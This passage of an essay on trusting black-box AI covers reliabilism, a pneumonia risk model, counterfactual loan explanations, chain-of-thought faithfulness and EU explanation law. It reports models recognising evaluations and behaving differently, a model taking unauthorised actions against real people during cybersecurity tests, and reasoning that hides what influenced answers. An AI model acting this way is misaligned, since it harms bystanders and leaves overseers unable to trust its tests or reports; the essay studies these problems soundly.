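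Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend this argument, which they call computational reliabilism. Their example is dose-AI, an imaginary program that calculates chemotherapy doses. They hold that medical staff are justified in believing its results if a reliable algorithm produced them, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. In their formal version, a reliable system's next results are more likely to be trustworthy than those of an unreliable system that has been lucky so far.

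This is hard to deny, but staff also need to know which kind of system they have. Like the two cash machines with equal records, two programs could each have recommended 500 correct doses even though one had met only the kind of cancer it handles well. To tell such programs apart, Durán and Jongsma list four indicators of reliability:

- Developers have compared the program's results with known solutions and with experimental data.
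- They have checked whether the results depend on questionable simplifications in the model.
- Methods like the ones they used have a history of success.
- Experts in the field have judged the system sound.

Several of these indicators require help from people who know how the program was made, so under computational reliabilism, a good record is not enough to justify trust. Durán and Jongsma even accept transparency as a further indicator, and deny only that it could justify trust by itself.

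Durán and Jongsma also limit their argument, since a doctor may be justified in believing a result without being justified in acting on it. Suppose a reliable program warns that a premature baby is likely to develop sepsis, a life-threatening infection. One doctor gives antibiotics at once to be safe. Another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. They trust the program equally but disagree about which risk to take. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) found some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but still saw reasons for fear.

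### A behavioral box

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a February 2026 position paper by Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, proposes to stop giving users simplified explanations of complex AI models. Such a model would instead be treated as a "behavioral box", with qualified experts verifying its outputs and certifying its performance. The paper argues that a user could rely on an AI system because she trusts the experts who tested it, just as a patient takes a prescribed drug she doesn't understand because she trusts her doctor and pharmacist.

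They also argue that explanations can do harm. They cite a study of 457 clinicians in which a biased AI system with explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help the clinicians recognise the bias. This fits the apartment experiments, where seeing the formula made people worse at correcting its mistakes.

Some outputs are easier to verify than others. A programmer can test a piece of code before using it, and a pathologist can look at a slide again. But if a program estimates a patient's risk of death at 7%, nobody can check that figure from her case alone. Whether she lives or dies won't show if the estimate was right, and her doctor has to choose a treatment before then. Experts can only check the program's estimates against what happened to past patients and assume that future patients will be similar.

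Afroogh and colleagues mention programs for predicting sepsis that turned out to detect patterns in the hospital's workflow instead of learning about the disease. A program like that could do well for years and then fail when the hospital changes its routines. Afroogh and colleagues think looking inside models helps developers find faults and evaluate safety, but they object to presenting the results to users as the reasons for a decision.

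### The patients with asthma

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s that shows how the similarity premise can fail. Researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. The most accurate programs were neural networks, which scored 0.86 on one set of patients, while logistic regression, a simpler statistical method, scored 0.77. The score is the chance that a program gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived, so guessing would score 0.5.

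Another program in the project produced rules that people could read. According to one of them, pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying than other patients. Asthma actually makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the rule was true of the hospital records because patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often.

Some invented figures show what could have happened if a hospital had followed the program's advice:

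| Pneumonia patients | Deaths under usual care | Program's prediction | Deaths if treated at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| With asthma | 5% | 5% | 25% |
| Without asthma | 11% | 11% | 13% |

The predictions are perfect for patients who get the usual care. But a hospital that used them to decide whom to send home would first discharge the patients who most needed to stay.

Testing the program on more records would not have revealed the problem. Researchers normally train a program on some patients and test it on others, and the data that Caruana and colleagues used had 9,847 patients for training and 4,352 for testing. But both groups had received the same kind of care. The test patients with asthma had also gone to intensive care, and most had survived, so a program would score better by calling them low-risk than by correctly treating asthma as dangerous.

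A defender of the black box can say that the program did its task correctly and that the hospital would have used it for a different one. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2022) partly agrees, saying the model is good for health insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. The defender can also point out that a clinical trial would have exposed the mistake without anyone looking inside the program, but patients might have died in that trial.

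Someone could also have found the mistake from outside, without harming anyone, by changing "no asthma" to "asthma" in a patient's record and watching the neural network's prediction fall. But they would have had to think of trying it. The records contained 46 facts about each patient, which can form 1,035 pairs and 15,180 groups of three, and a neural network can respond to any combination.

The researchers knew several ways to correct the neural networks for asthma, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed correcting. For example, pregnant women might also have received more aggressive treatment and survived more often because of it. The researchers chose logistic regression instead, even though it was less accurate.

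Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues tried a method that adds up a separate score for each of the 46 facts and for ten pairs of them. It displays each score as a graph, so a doctor can read the whole model in 56 graphs. The asthma pattern appeared again. The model also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspected a similar cause. They could correct such a pattern by redrawing or removing its graph. The readable model scored 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression on the same patients.

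This result weakens the argument that readable models lead to deaths because they are less accurate. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, respond to writers who suggested that preferring such models may be a "lethal prejudice". The pneumonia researchers could have a readable model with little or no loss of accuracy. But they were working with a table of 46 columns and a model that 56 graphs could summarise, and nobody can summarise a large language model that way.

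### Models that recognise tests

Drug trials are good evidence largely because a tablet works the same way in a trial as it does at home. Some machines behave differently when tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and only then turned the pollution controls fully on. Researchers discovered the difference by measuring the exhaust on ordinary roads, so in this case a more realistic test was enough.

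AI models can learn to recognise tests without anyone programming them to. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. Models may respond to signs such as a contrived story, and making tests more realistic gets harder as models get better at noticing these signs. This threatens the similarity premise because a model may behave differently when it is being tested. Moore's theorem left open whether anyone would ever build a machine that behaves differently after the test, but developers now have to measure how often their models recognise a test.

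In November 2026, Anthropic used an automated behavioural audit to look for evidence that Claude Mythos 5.2 treated situations as tests. The blogger cheema (2026) explains the method in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored the evidence. In 43% of transcripts, the judge linked treating the situation as a test to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 32%, 35% and 36% for three earlier models.

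The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation in the British government, reported a much higher figure for a pre-release version of the same model. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it acts as intended (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). The two figures measure different things, since a model can consider this possibility without changing what it does.

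Suppose a model behaves well in 100 tests. A pessimist might count only those it did not recognise as tests. The table shows how much this could matter if the model recognised none, 43% or 96% of them.

| Tests recognised | Tests that still count | Failure rates these rule out with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | above 3% |
| 43 | 57 | above 5% |
| 96 | 4 | above 53% |

This is probably too pessimistic, because a model may behave well in a test it recognises for the same reasons that it behaves well elsewhere. Anthropic encourages Claude to act consistently whether or not it appears to be in a test. How far to discount such a test depends on how much the model's behaviour changes when it recognises the test. cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of this change, including whether it was for the better or the worse.

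Bad behaviour in a recognised test is harder to dismiss. AISI (2026) reported that in July AI models took unauthorised actions against real, uninvolved people during its cybersecurity tests. The actions caused no real-world harm. The most serious case involved an earlier model, Mythos 5.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. In its written reasoning, the model often gave invalid grounds for concluding that the people were simulated. It also often attacked when, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model describes the situation as a simulation in its reasoning. A model that can mistake real people for simulated ones may do the same things in the real world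 that it does in a test it recognises.

Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. The improvement could have come from better training or from greater awareness of being tested. As with a shortfall in a sub-postmaster's accounts, more results of the same kind will not show which cause was responsible.

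### Evidence from inside

Testers could separate these causes if they could see when a model was treating a situation as a test and prevent it from doing so. Mechanistic interpretability, which studies how the internal mechanisms of neural networks relate to their behaviour, could be used for this. Anthropic's 43% figure already depends on readings of the model's internal states.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, asks whether understanding how models work makes them safer. Developers commonly train models on people's judgements of their answers and have testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Barez and colleagues argue that these methods are not reliable against a model that behaves well in training while pursuing another goal. Such a model could have the same record as a safe one. But if the two would behave differently in some future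 situation, they must already differ internally, and researchers may be able to find the difference before that situation occurs.

To study test recognition, researchers might look for a pattern of activations that appears when a model processes tests but not when it processes ordinary work. Because a network can contain information it doesn't use, they would then suppress the pattern and run the model again. If its behaviour became worse, its good results had probably depended partly on recognising the tests. The size of the change would be the kind of estimate cheema wants.

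This kind of evidence covers only part of a large model. Doctors could read all 56 graphs of the pneumonia model, but researchers who find no hidden goal in a language model may have missed one that their tools can't detect. Barez and colleagues say it is unclear whether current methods are suitable or sufficient for the most serious failures that behavioural methods miss. They warn that partial or incorrect understanding can create false confidence.

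Explanations of a model's internals are also hard to validate. Some tools find different features when researchers retrain them from a different random start. Durán and Jongsma object that a program used to explain another program is itself opaque, so using one only moves the problem. Afroogh and colleagues present a dilemma for explanations that use a second, simpler model. If the simpler model matches the original completely, the original was not really a black box. If it doesn't, someone needs a third model to explain how the two are related, and so on.

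This dilemma assumes that an explanation must be complete to be useful. A street map leaves out nearly everything about a city, but a visitor can still test it by following it to the station. Likewise, researchers who claim that a pattern of activations represents a model's recognition that it is being tested can predict what will happen when they suppress that pattern, then check whether it does.

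Researchers still have to run the model to check a prediction based on its inner workings, so evidence from inside can't replace evidence from behaviour. A detector of whether a model recognises a test also needs its own record. Researchers have to try it on conversations they already know to be tests or real use, and it may fail on a new kind of test, so the similarity premise applies to the detector as well as to the model.

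Even a poor detector can help if its mistakes are unrelated to those of other methods. Suppose behavioural tests miss one dangerous model in ten and an internal check misses half. If their mistakes are unrelated, only one dangerous model in twenty will pass both. But if the internal check misses every dangerous model that the behavioural tests miss, one in ten will still pass both.

### When a record is enough

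A good record is enough to justify trust in a spam filter, because the filter handles an enormous number of messages and users can see and correct most of its mistakes. Spammers keep changing their methods, so last year's record is weak evidence of how well the filter works today, but it builds a new record every day.

A good record can also justify trust in a program that reads X-rays, if doctors later find out which patients were ill. But each hospital should check the program on its own patients and equipment. Durán and Jongsma point out that the AI system Watson for Oncology was not equally reliable at a cancer centre in New York and a hospital in Copenhagen.

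The pneumonia program needed more than a good record, because following its advice would have changed the care that made its predictions accurate. A hospital considering such a program needs a readable model or a carefully supervised trial. When a failure would be disastrous and has to be extremely rare, as with an aircraft's flight controls, engineers may be unable to collect a long enough record before the machine goes into service. They then have to rely partly on what they know about how the parts work and fail.

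The argument from reliability is weakest for AI agents that carry out long tasks on their own. They face more varied situations than any set of tests covers, they can do serious damage, and they may recognise when they are being tested. In medicine, a 2025 review by Blackman found a compelling case against autonomous black-box systems, but not against every AI system that lacks an explanation. Evidence from their inner workings is not yet strong enough to justify trust in autonomous agents either.

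People can still rely on an agent they don't fully trust if they limit what it can do and require a person's approval for anything that can't be undone. They can also use another AI system to watch it and stop it before it causes harm. Such monitors typically read the agent's actions and the text in which it reasons about its plans. That text helps only if it reflects what the agent is going to do, and AISI found that several properties that make this kind of monitoring possible are weakening.

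## Explaining an output without describing the mechanism

Anyone who monitors an AI agent by reading its written reasoning relies on the agent's explanation of what it is doing. When a program turns down a loan application, the applicant may also get an explanation, usually in a letter from the lender. Either explanation can be convincing but wrong about what produced the output.

An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the system reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that confusing the two is dangerous. Suppose a program rejects a loan applicant because of her postcode, but the lender's letter gives low income as the reason. If her income is low, she will probably believe the letter and look no further, whereas a garbled explanation would have made her suspicious.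 Jacovi and Goldberg think that when an explanation has legal consequences, a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst kind.

A person can explain an output in several ways without describing the mechanism that produced it. They can look for a change to the input that would have changed the output, or fit a simpler model to the system's outputs and describe that model instead. If the system can write, they can also ask it to explain the output.

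### Changing the input to explain the output

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, a lender might tell someone who earns £30,000 that she would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed that people should get such explanations for automated decisions about them.

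They argued that an explanation can help people understand a decision, contest it, or learn what to change to get a better one next time. In their view, none of this requires describing the program's internal logic, which would be hard to do anyway. Even the small neural network they trained to predict law students' grades had 941 adjustable weights, and larger networks have millions. Companies also want to protect trade secrets and stop applicants from gaming the system. A counterfactual avoids these problems because it describes only how the decision depends on facts about the applicant.

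Wachter and colleagues defended calling this an explanation by comparing it with people's reasons for their beliefs. Suppose a man trusts a coworker only because she is a Capricorn, and would stop if he learned she was a Leo. Her star sign explains his trust, even though star signs have nothing to do with trustworthiness and we know nothing about what happens in his brain.

To find a counterfactual, they start with the applicant's real data, x, and search for similar data, x′, to which the program f would give the desired score, y′. The search makes this quantity as small as possible:

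λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The squared part measures how far the program's score still is from the target, and d measures how much the search has changed the data. The search increases the weight λ until the score is close enough to the target. For d, the paper suggests dividing the change in each variable by how far that variable typically lies from its median, then adding the results. This usually gives a counterfactual that changes only a few variables, which makes it easy to understand. The applicant doesn't have to see inside the program, but an efficient search uses the network's weights to calculate which changes will move the score most.

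The choice of d matters a great deal. In their first attempt with the law students, Wachter and colleagues ignored the different scales of grades and exam scores. For one student with a grade average of 2.7, the search returned an average of 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at 4. When they corrected for scale, the returned grades became realistic. For Black students, though, the search also changed their race to white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race.

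The search left white students' race unchanged, even though the same network was using race to predict their grades too. A counterfactual includes only some of the facts that a decision depends on, so the absence of race from one doesn't show that the network ignored it.

### Two lenders with the same explanation

This limitation can matter to an applicant even when the rules are very simple. Suppose lender A approves a loan if income minus debt is at least £20,000, and lender B approves it if income is at least £55,000. Someone with an income of £50,000 and a debt of £35,000 applies to both. Both turn her down and truthfully tell her that another £5,000 of income would have been enough.

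| Income | Debt | Income minus debt | Lender A | Lender B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 35 | 15 | refuses | refuses |
| 55 | 35 | 20 | approves | approves |
| 50 | 30 | 20 | approves | refuses |
| 55 | 40 | 15 | refuses | approves |

Suppose she can't get a pay rise but has savings of 5. If she uses them to repay part of her debt, lender A will approve the loan and lender B will turn her down again. She can't tell this from the explanations, which are identical.

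Even if she follows the advice and gets the rise, lender A will refuse her again if she borrows another 5 to buy a car. As Wachter and colleagues define it, a counterfactual holds only if all other variables stay the same, and applicants may not realise how much depends on that condition.

The explanation is even less helpful if she wants to contest the decision. Suppose both lenders recorded her debt incorrectly and she really owes 30. With the correct figure, lender A would have approved the loan, but lender B would still have refused it. Since both lenders mentioned only her income, she has no reason to check the debt figure they recorded.

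Lender A could equally have told her that 5 less debt would have been enough. Which explanation she gets depends on how the lender measures distance. If incomes typically lie 10 from their median and debts typically lie 5 from theirs, a change of 5 counts as 0.5 for income but 1 for debt, so the search will return the explanation about income. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals. One about debt would have shown her that lender A considers debt.

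Lenders A and B behave differently, so the example shows that she needs to know more of the input-output relation than one counterfactual provides, not that she needs to know the mechanism. The lender could put a form on its website where she can enter any income and debt and see the decision. This would answer all her questions about those figures without revealing the mechanism. A form would work less well for a program that uses 46 facts about each person, like the one for pneumonia patients, because she wouldn't know which combinations to try. For a rule as short as lender A's, it is easiest to tell her the rule.

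### Fitting a simpler model

If the rule is too complicated to describe, the lender can fit a simpler model, known as a surrogate, to the program's decisions. Suppose an analyst doesn't know lender A's rule but has its decisions on 1,000 applicants, all of whom owed 35. The surrogate "approve if income is at least 55" matches all these decisions. It is also lender B's rule, and anyone who relied on it would conclude that lender A ignores debt.

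Many surrogates are designed to be local, approximating the program only for cases similar to the one being explained. Wachter and colleagues objected that such a model can be arbitrarily inaccurate for other inputs, and that nobody had worked out how to convey this to a layperson. The designer of a local model has to trade off its fidelity to the program, its simplicity and the range of cases it covers. Even for a program with a single variable, different local models can give very different estimates of how much that variable matters.

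The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objects to explaining opaque models after the fact. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that doing so is likely to perpetuate bad practices and could cause catastrophic harm to society. She wants designers to build readable models instead. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which she co-wrote, goes further and expresses doubt that a high-stakes decision ever needs a black box. It also criticizes most people who use machine learning for never trying to build a readable model.

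Her objection is strong in the case of loans. If a short rule matches 95% of a program's decisions, it disagrees with the program about one applicant in twenty, so it can't explain those decisions. If it matches every decision, the lender could use the rule instead of the program. A lender that keeps the program has to show that its extra accuracy justifies making decisions the lender can't properly explain.

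Some reply that we don't hold people to this standard. When a loan officer turns someone down, we ask for his reasons without asking what his neurons were doing. He couldn't tell us anyway, since even neuroscientists don't know all the details of how their own brains work (Anthropic, 2025, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*). The reasons he gives may also differ from the ones that led to his decision, since people often make up a justification after they have acted, as *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) points out.

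The reply is right that a good reason doesn't have to describe a mechanism. If the officer says he requires an income of 55 and then approves someone with 50, we can see the inconsistency without knowing anything about his brain. Programs are easier to test this way because a tester can rerun the same application with one figure changed, while the officer would remember the first version.

But the reply doesn't answer Rudin's main point, because a bank can replace its program with a readable one, which it can't do with its loan officer's brain. The reply is more convincing for large language models, since nobody knows how to build a readable model that can do what they do.

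### How Claude added 36 and 59

Language models can answer questions about themselves, and their answers usually sound reasonable. In 2025, Anthropic researchers compared one such answer with what they could see inside the model. Their paper, published on the company's research site Transformer Circuits Thread, describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. They traced which of the model's features, meaning internal patterns that stand for something recognisable, contributed to the sum.

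The model got 95 by using two methods at once and combining their results. Some features estimated the sum by adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, which gave about 92. Others used only the last digits, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5.

The researchers confirmed the role of the last-digit features in a different task, completing a citation with its year of publication. The model correctly predicted 1995, in effect adding the volume number, 36, to 1959. When the researchers replaced the features for "6 plus 9" with those for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998, as it should if the model was using these features to work out the last digit.

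They then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. This is the method children learn at school, but the researchers found no sign that the model had used it. They think this is because the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people had written, but had to learn on its own how to add in a single step. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) makes the more general point that a model generates its explanation in the same way as any other output, without access to information about how it made the prediction. Dourish's accounts were supposed to stay causally connected to the activity they described, but nothing guarantees that connection for a model's explanations.

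The reply is still useful to a child who wants to check that 95 is right, because the method is valid and gives that answer. But it could mislead someone who wants to predict what the model can do. Carrying works for numbers of any length, so a person who believed the reply might expect the model to add two twenty-digit numbers just as reliably without writing out the steps.

This was one sum by a small model, and Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of what the model computes. The model had also answered before anyone asked for an explanation. When a model writes out its reasoning first, it can use what it has written, so the text may be part of what produces the answer. The researchers found that this sometimes happens. When Claude 3.5 Haiku needed the square root of 0.64 for a problem, the steps it wrote matched its internal features. But when given a problem involving the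 cosine of a large number and a hint that the answer was 4, it worked backwards from the hint and invented a cosine value that would lead to 4.

### Hints that models don't mention

The reasoning a model writes before its answer is known as its chain of thought. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set out four conditions for it to be a faithful explanation:

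- Each step must matter to the answer, so that replacing a step with its opposite would change the answer.
- The answer must depend on the steps, and not on something else that the steps merely justify.
- The steps must include every important cause.
- The steps must follow proper standards of reasoning.

Barez and colleagues don't require a model to write down every computation. Their condition about proper reasoning seems out of place, because a model that reasons badly and reports it accurately is being faithful, as they partly concede. Their condition about causes is easy to test, since a researcher can add a cause to the prompt and see whether the model mentions it.

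Chen, Benton and colleagues ran the best-known test of this kind in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave two models trained to reason at length multiple-choice questions from two standard benchmarks, MMLU and GPQA, with and without a hint about the answer, using six kinds of hint. If a model answered A without the hint and C with a hint pointing to C, the hint had presumably changed its answer, and faithful reasoning would mention it. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning. When training led a model to exploit hints more often, it mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

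Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. He asked 498 questions without a hint and with each of six kinds, which took 41,832 runs, and found 10,276 cases in which a model changed its answer to the one in the hint. Overall, the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models were not reliably better. It also depended on the hint:

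| Where the suggested answer supposedly came from | Share of cases in which the model acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model's own answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question | 69.9% |
| The automatic grading system | 77.7% |
| Unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

These percentages depend heavily on the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's version and 39% in the original, perhaps because his hints were more explicit and he counted acknowledgements more generously. The counting method made a large difference even within his own data. For the professor's opinion, he got 53.9% when another AI model judged whether the reasoning relied on it, but 97.3% with a method that first searched for phrases such as "professor believes". The second method evidently also counted reasoning that mentioned the professor without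 admitting to following the opinion.

Users often read only the final answer. In a rougher count based on keywords, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the answers. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B referred to the hint in 93% of its reasoning and none of its answers. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement, but they may be leaving out most of their reasoning to keep the answer short. Either way, someone who reads only the answer learns very little about what influenced it.

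Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that these tests mistake an incomplete explanation for an unfaithful one. Any short text must leave out most of what happens in a large network. In some of the models they studied, more than half of the reasoning that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. Giving models more room to write also made them mention hints more often, up to 90% of the time in some settings. This fits poorly with the finding that unfaithful reasoning tends to be longer, though that finding came from other models.

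Omission alone doesn't make an explanation false, but it matters what the model left out. If a doctor asks a model for a diagnosis and mentions her own suspicion, she wants to know whether the model reached the same conclusion independently. An explanation that leaves out her suspicion's influence on the answer will make her too confident, even if every sentence in it is true.

The problem also occurs without planted hints. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for contradictions in models' answers to ordinary questions. A model might answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when asked whether it is shorter, giving a different argument each time. At least one of those arguments can't be the real reason for the answer. Models trained to reason at length did better, but not perfectly.

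Many researchers rely on a model's written reasoning anyway. Barez and colleagues used an AI model to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought reasoning, and estimated that 21.7% relied on it as an account of how a model works or as a safeguard. The figure was 40% among the 35 papers on medical AI.

### Testing explanations by prediction

By 2026, hint tests were becoming less informative because newer models were less likely to fall for the hints. Anthropic wrote in its documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) proposed a test that doesn't require a model to make mistakes. A faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do in similar cases.

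They asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, to make yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain them. Other AI models then predicted what each model would decide about a slightly different patient, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provided:

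(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the explanation removed 30% of their errors. On this measure, the 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, so each model's explanations contained some information about how it decides.

About 6% to 9% of the explanations from the larger models in the study misled all five predictors. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, and its stated reason was the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. The principle would have seemed reasonable to a reader, but it evidently had not determined the choice.

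Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one written by a different model that had given the same answer. The model's own explanation was slightly more useful, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points on their measure. They conclude that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) found no sign of this in *Would this change your answer?*, where they trained two small models to predict their own behaviour and each other's. The studies used different models and tasks, so their results don't strictly contradict each other, but any advantage appears to be small.

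Models do worse when they have to say what would have changed their own answers. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), seven models judged, for example, whether a house would sell for more than $1.5 million, then described a change that would have reversed their judgement. The changes usually worked but were far larger than necessary. In 46% of cases where OpenAI's o3 had to make a house expensive enough, it proposed the largest one possible, with 10,000 square feet and the maximum number of floors, bedrooms and bathrooms. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the models usually proposed one that was too small. On a similar task about people's incomes, the share of changes that worked fell from 97% to 36%. A lender using such a model might tell an applicant that she would qualify with an income of a million pounds,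 which is true but useless to her, or with £51,000, when she would need more.

Changing the input and running the model again is safer than asking it what would happen. Karvonen and colleagues built a system that automates such tests. In one case, the model Gemma 3 misread code containing a function called randomNum. In 26 of 30 attempts, it gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9, when the correct range is 2 to 11. The function's two inputs had the misleading names "max" and "min". When the system renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake only once in 30 attempts. An investigation like this costs one or two dollars.

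The researchers also tested whether an AI agent could better predict which changes to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour if it had tools that describe the model's activations in words. None of the three tools improved its predictions. The tools usually detected both the misleading feature and the behaviour, but hardly ever showed that one caused the other.

This is good evidence for the black-box approach in cases where someone can rerun the system with a changed input. Karvonen and colleagues didn't let the agent alter the activations, the method Anthropic used to confirm its account of addition. They also point out that the tools matter most when no one can run a clean experiment, such as when checking whether a model behaved well because it silently recognised a test.

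Barez and colleagues recommend using chains of thought for communication and monitoring, but never as sufficient evidence of how a model reached its answer. The results from 2026 support this. A model's explanation of itself is worth reading, but anyone who plans to act on it should first test what it implies. Companies have since released stronger models, whose explanations may be better or worse.

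### What the law requires

A person rejected by a program usually can't run it again, so she depends on what the law requires the company to tell her. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet, using an automated assessment, had found the customer's credit insufficient. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. An Austrian court ruled in a final decision that Dun & Bradstreet had not provided this information. When the customer tried to enforce the ruling, the court handling enforcement asked the EU's highest court what the company had to do.

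The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on case C-203/22 on 27 February 2025. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. A complex formula or algorithm doesn't meet this requirement, because most people could not understand it. A detailed description of every step doesn't meet it either. The court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell customers how far different data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

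When Wachter and colleagues proposed their method in 2017, they thought the GDPR contained no binding right to an explanation. The court has now found one and endorsed their method as a possible way of satisfying it. But the court seems to require more than a single counterfactual. If lender A tells an applicant only that 5 more income would have been enough, she still doesn't know that the lender used her debt. The words "actually applied" also seem to rule out a plausible explanation that doesn't match what the program did. It is less clear what they require for a neural network with millions of weights, where even the company may not be able to state the principles.

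Companies can't refuse simply by claiming a trade secret. They have to show the disputed information to a court or the data protection authority, which then decides how much the customer may see. An expert could therefore inspect the mechanism on behalf of a customer who wouldn't understand it.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to an explanation of an AI system's role in certain decisions that significantly affect them, and of the main elements of the decision. agentliability-eu's guide *EU AI Act Article 86* explains that the duty falls on the organisation that uses the system, not its maker. The right also applies when a person makes the final decision based on the system's output, whereas the GDPR's rules on automated decisions cover only those made entirely by machine. The Article 86 right applies only to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as assessing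 creditworthiness, and excludes some of those uses.

Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. A week earlier, an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus came into force. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that the amendment kept 2 August as the general starting date but postponed it for certain duties and categories of system. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the listed high-risk systems.

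This leaves it unclear whether Article 86 applies yet. Article 86 is not in the chapter that sets out the requirements for high-risk systems, so it has arguably applied since August 2026. But a right concerning high-risk systems arguably has no effect until the rules for those systems apply. If a program alone refused an applicant, the applicant has a stronger claim under the GDPR until December 2027. If a loan officer made the final decision after looking at the program's score, the applicant may have to rely on Article 86, and the lender can dispute that it applies yet.
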